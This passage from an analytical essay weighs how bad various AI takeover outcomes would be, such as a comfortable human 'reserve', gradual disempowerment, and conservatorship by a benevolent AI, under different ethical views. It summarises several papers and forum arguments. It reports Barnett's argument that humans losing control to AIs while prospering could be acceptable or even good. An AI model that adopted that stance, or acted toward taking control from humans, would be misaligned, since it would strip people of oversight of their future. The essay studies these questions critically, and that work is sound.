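| 60% | 40% | No | No |

The reserve's own value hardly affects the result, because a one-in-a-billion chance of release is worth as much as the reserve, and a one-in-a-million chance is worth a thousand times as much. If q, the chance of release, is 1%, making release impossible destroys 99.99999% of the remaining expected value, and release multiplies that value by about 100.

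The example uses an optimistic estimate of what release would bring. If the AI had already used up 90% of the universe, a 50% chance of release would be worth only 5% of the original total, so the expected loss would be 95%.

The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have been certain to get the whole universe. If they had only a probability b of getting it, and would otherwise have got almost nothing, a reserve with a probability q of release loses about 1 − q/b of the expected value. Nesov, whose forecasts appeared earlier, gives humanity a 2% chance of obtaining a significant part of the reachable universe. If b is 2%, a reserve with a 1% chance of release loses about half of the expected value instead of 99%, and one with a 2% chance loses nothing.

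A pessimist therefore has to count the same takeover as a smaller catastrophe. Greaves accepts a version of this, in which a bad outcome that was already almost certain is not an existential catastrophe when it arrives, although avoiding it would be a eucatastrophe. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out, it compares the outcome with the best that humanity could have reached. That seems closer to what most people mean by a loss of potential, but it makes every failure to achieve something wonderful look like a disaster.

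### If only people now alive count

The example also assumes a total view of value, on which a future is better the more wellbeing it contains, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The simplest version counts only people who already exist.

On that version, someone who could make good use of no more than one star would lose nothing in the reserve, whatever the value of q. A billionth of the reachable universe would be some 400 billion stars, or about 50 for each person now alive.

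Bostrom argues that a person-affecting view does not easily settle the matter. With mature technology, people might live as long as their resources lasted, so someone with a billion times more resources could have a billion times more life. If all the extra life is worth having, each person in the reserve loses as large a share as humanity does in the first calculation. That is possible, but few people now alive would think 50 stars left them with almost nothing.

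The total view also has the awkward implication that a war that killed 99% of people, if followed by a full recovery, would be far better than a comfortable reserve in which nobody died early. Someone who counts only people now alive would reverse that ranking. Bostrom quotes similar reasoning from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and have a long history ahead of them.

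The two views also disagree about how bad a gentle extinction would be. A commenter on *Levels of Doom* recalls a poll about a future in which everyone now alive lives happily and dies of old age, but no more babies are born. On the total view, nearly all the value of the future is lost, even if an AI keeps perfect records. On the simplest person-affecting view, the main losers are people who wanted children or hoped that something they cared about would continue.

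The two views agree on other cases. If an AI kills everyone to make its archive, that is a catastrophe on both views. A miserable reserve is also bad on both, though on the total view the misery adds little to a loss that is already almost complete. And if losing control is bad for the people who lose it, that harm counts on either view.

Some objections to a closed reserve do not depend on adding up wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, a more just society and the traditions people hope to pass on. A reserve could allow some of this to continue but would drastically limit the rest. Bostrom adds that people may be confused about what is valuable and should keep their options open, which people in a closed reserve could not do.

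Views that give strong priority to preventing suffering may lead to the opposite conclusion. If a civilisation spread across galaxies would contain a great deal of misery, a small, happy reserve might be better. Greaves notes that people who do not regard early extinction as very bad need another standard for what counts as a catastrophe.

### Losing control gradually

Humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, who spend much of their pay, so companies have reason to make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, and they rely on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

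If AI does these jobs better, a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rivals. States funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies might be similar. Paying everyone an income would replace lost wages, but it would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

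Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people struggle to afford land, energy or food, or live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while AIs make most of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. They call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life does not fall.

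Absolute disempowerment would be terrible on almost any view. The claim that relative disempowerment would also be terrible is easier to dispute, because it depends on how much value people would have created with the resources they no longer control. The forecast of disempowerment is uncertain too. Voters might protect their influence while they still have some, or the same pressures might leave power with a few people who own the AIs, which would disempower most of humanity but not all of it.

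Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates three senses of "disempowerment". Domination is being subject to someone else's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for instance by finding food, friends and meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the direction of civilisation. People in a comfortable reserve would be disenfranchised, and they would also be dominated if the AI could interfere with them at will, but they need not be incapacitated.

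One of these harms can occur without the others. As Bales points out, an AI that neither needed people's labour nor feared their resistance would have little reason to control them, so it might take over civilisation and otherwise leave them alone. He mostly sets aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as existential only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. This could happen even while people remain numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI is not enough if people can still take them back, and even a very long loss of control does not prove that the loss is permanent.

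This standard is useful because it separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. The Menominee, for example, regained their tribal status 12 years after losing it, so their loss was not permanent. But the standard does not settle whether a 1% chance of regaining control is a "realistic" means of restoration, whereas an expected-value definition at least gives a figure for the loss.

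### Prosperity without control

Some people think it would be acceptable for humans to prosper without being in charge. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living and are generally treated well. In the other, AIs keep them poor and oppressed. Barnett considered the first acceptable and roughly what to expect by default. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction.

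Barnett made a related argument in a reply to Kulveit's forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and people do not generally regard that as bad. A gradual and peaceful loss of human power could likewise be good from an impartial point of view.

The comparison with aristocrats who lost power has some merit, because it is hard to justify permanent human rule just because the rulers are human. Greaves argues that another dominant species or an AI could replace humans without catastrophe if it had the intelligence and capacity for wellbeing that make humans morally important. But when aristocrats lost power, other people gained it, and the aristocrats' descendants could still vote, trade and hold office. If AIs have no experiences, nobody gains in the same way, and even if AIs do have experiences, humans might lose any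 say in how AIs treat them.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes almost the opposite view. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people can. People could follow its advice or choose for themselves and do worse. This would in effect place humanity under a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot. Krook argues that no reward could make up for this loss of autonomy. He compares the idea that one could to the claim by slavery's defenders in the American South that enslaved people were happy. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, answered that enslaved people sang most when they were most unhappy.

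Douglass's reply is a good reason to distrust what the powerful say about how content their dependants are. It does not support Krook's stronger claim that a person deprived of freedom can never be truly happy. "No reward" is also too strong, since a parent would readily accept a benevolent conservatorship if the alternative were the death of her children.

Krook is more persuasive about skills. He expects that people who leave their decisions to AI will become worse at making them. If so, a reserve's chance of release could fall with each generation even if the AI never changed its terms, because fewer people would be able to run a civilisation or want to try.

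### What to call it

Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(Doom)*, argues that people misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different outcomes. If AIs took the galaxies and left humanity the Solar System, many people would not call it doom, but it would clearly meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Someone could therefore give a 20% chance of doom and a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe without contradiction.

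Several commenters object to the definition. One finds it absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody has reached in the same category as everyone's violent death. The commenter adds that when people call a war existential for a country, they mean it could destroy the country, and they would think it dishonest to use the word for a war that only limited the country's growth. Someone replying defends the older meaning as a reminder that decisions made now could forfeit a vast future.

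Another commenter dislikes the threshold for existential catastrophe because a future that achieved 1% of humanity's potential would be wonderful, yet would probably count as a catastrophe. The commenter therefore counts only losses greater than about 99.999% of that potential, and suggests a different measure based on recent history. One unit is the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, and any future worth 1,000 units or less is extremely poor.

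The two tests can give opposite answers. Bostrom estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives if a billion people lived on it for a billion years. If those lives were as good as the happiest billion in 2024, an Earth-sized reserve would be worth ten million units and would easily pass the second test. But at a century each, those lives would total 10¹⁸ years, while Bostrom estimates that at least 10³⁴ years of human life are possible across the accessible universe. Confining humanity to the reserve would forfeit all but about one part in 10¹⁶ of that potential, so it would still be a catastrophe by the first test.

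A commenter also argues that anyone who thinks an AI would leave humans the Solar System should expect it to do broadly good things elsewhere, since its values cannot be wholly alien. But leaving humans the Solar System would be weak evidence of good values, because the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing one star among so many.

*Levels of Doom* suggests distinguishing between extinction, disempowerment and a truly good future. Otherwise, someone worried about extinction may argue for the much broader claim of existential risk, and someone who expects disempowerment may think that refuting predictions of extinction answers the worry. The essay adds that many people already feel powerless and content, so they see little difference between disempowerment and a good future.

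The most practical solution is to forecast extinction and existential catastrophe separately. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer a broader definition, but they also recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what someone means. Nesov puts the chance of extinction at about 20%, but the chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which includes comfortable disempowerment, at 98%. Someone who heard only the second figure could easily think he expected almost everyone to die.
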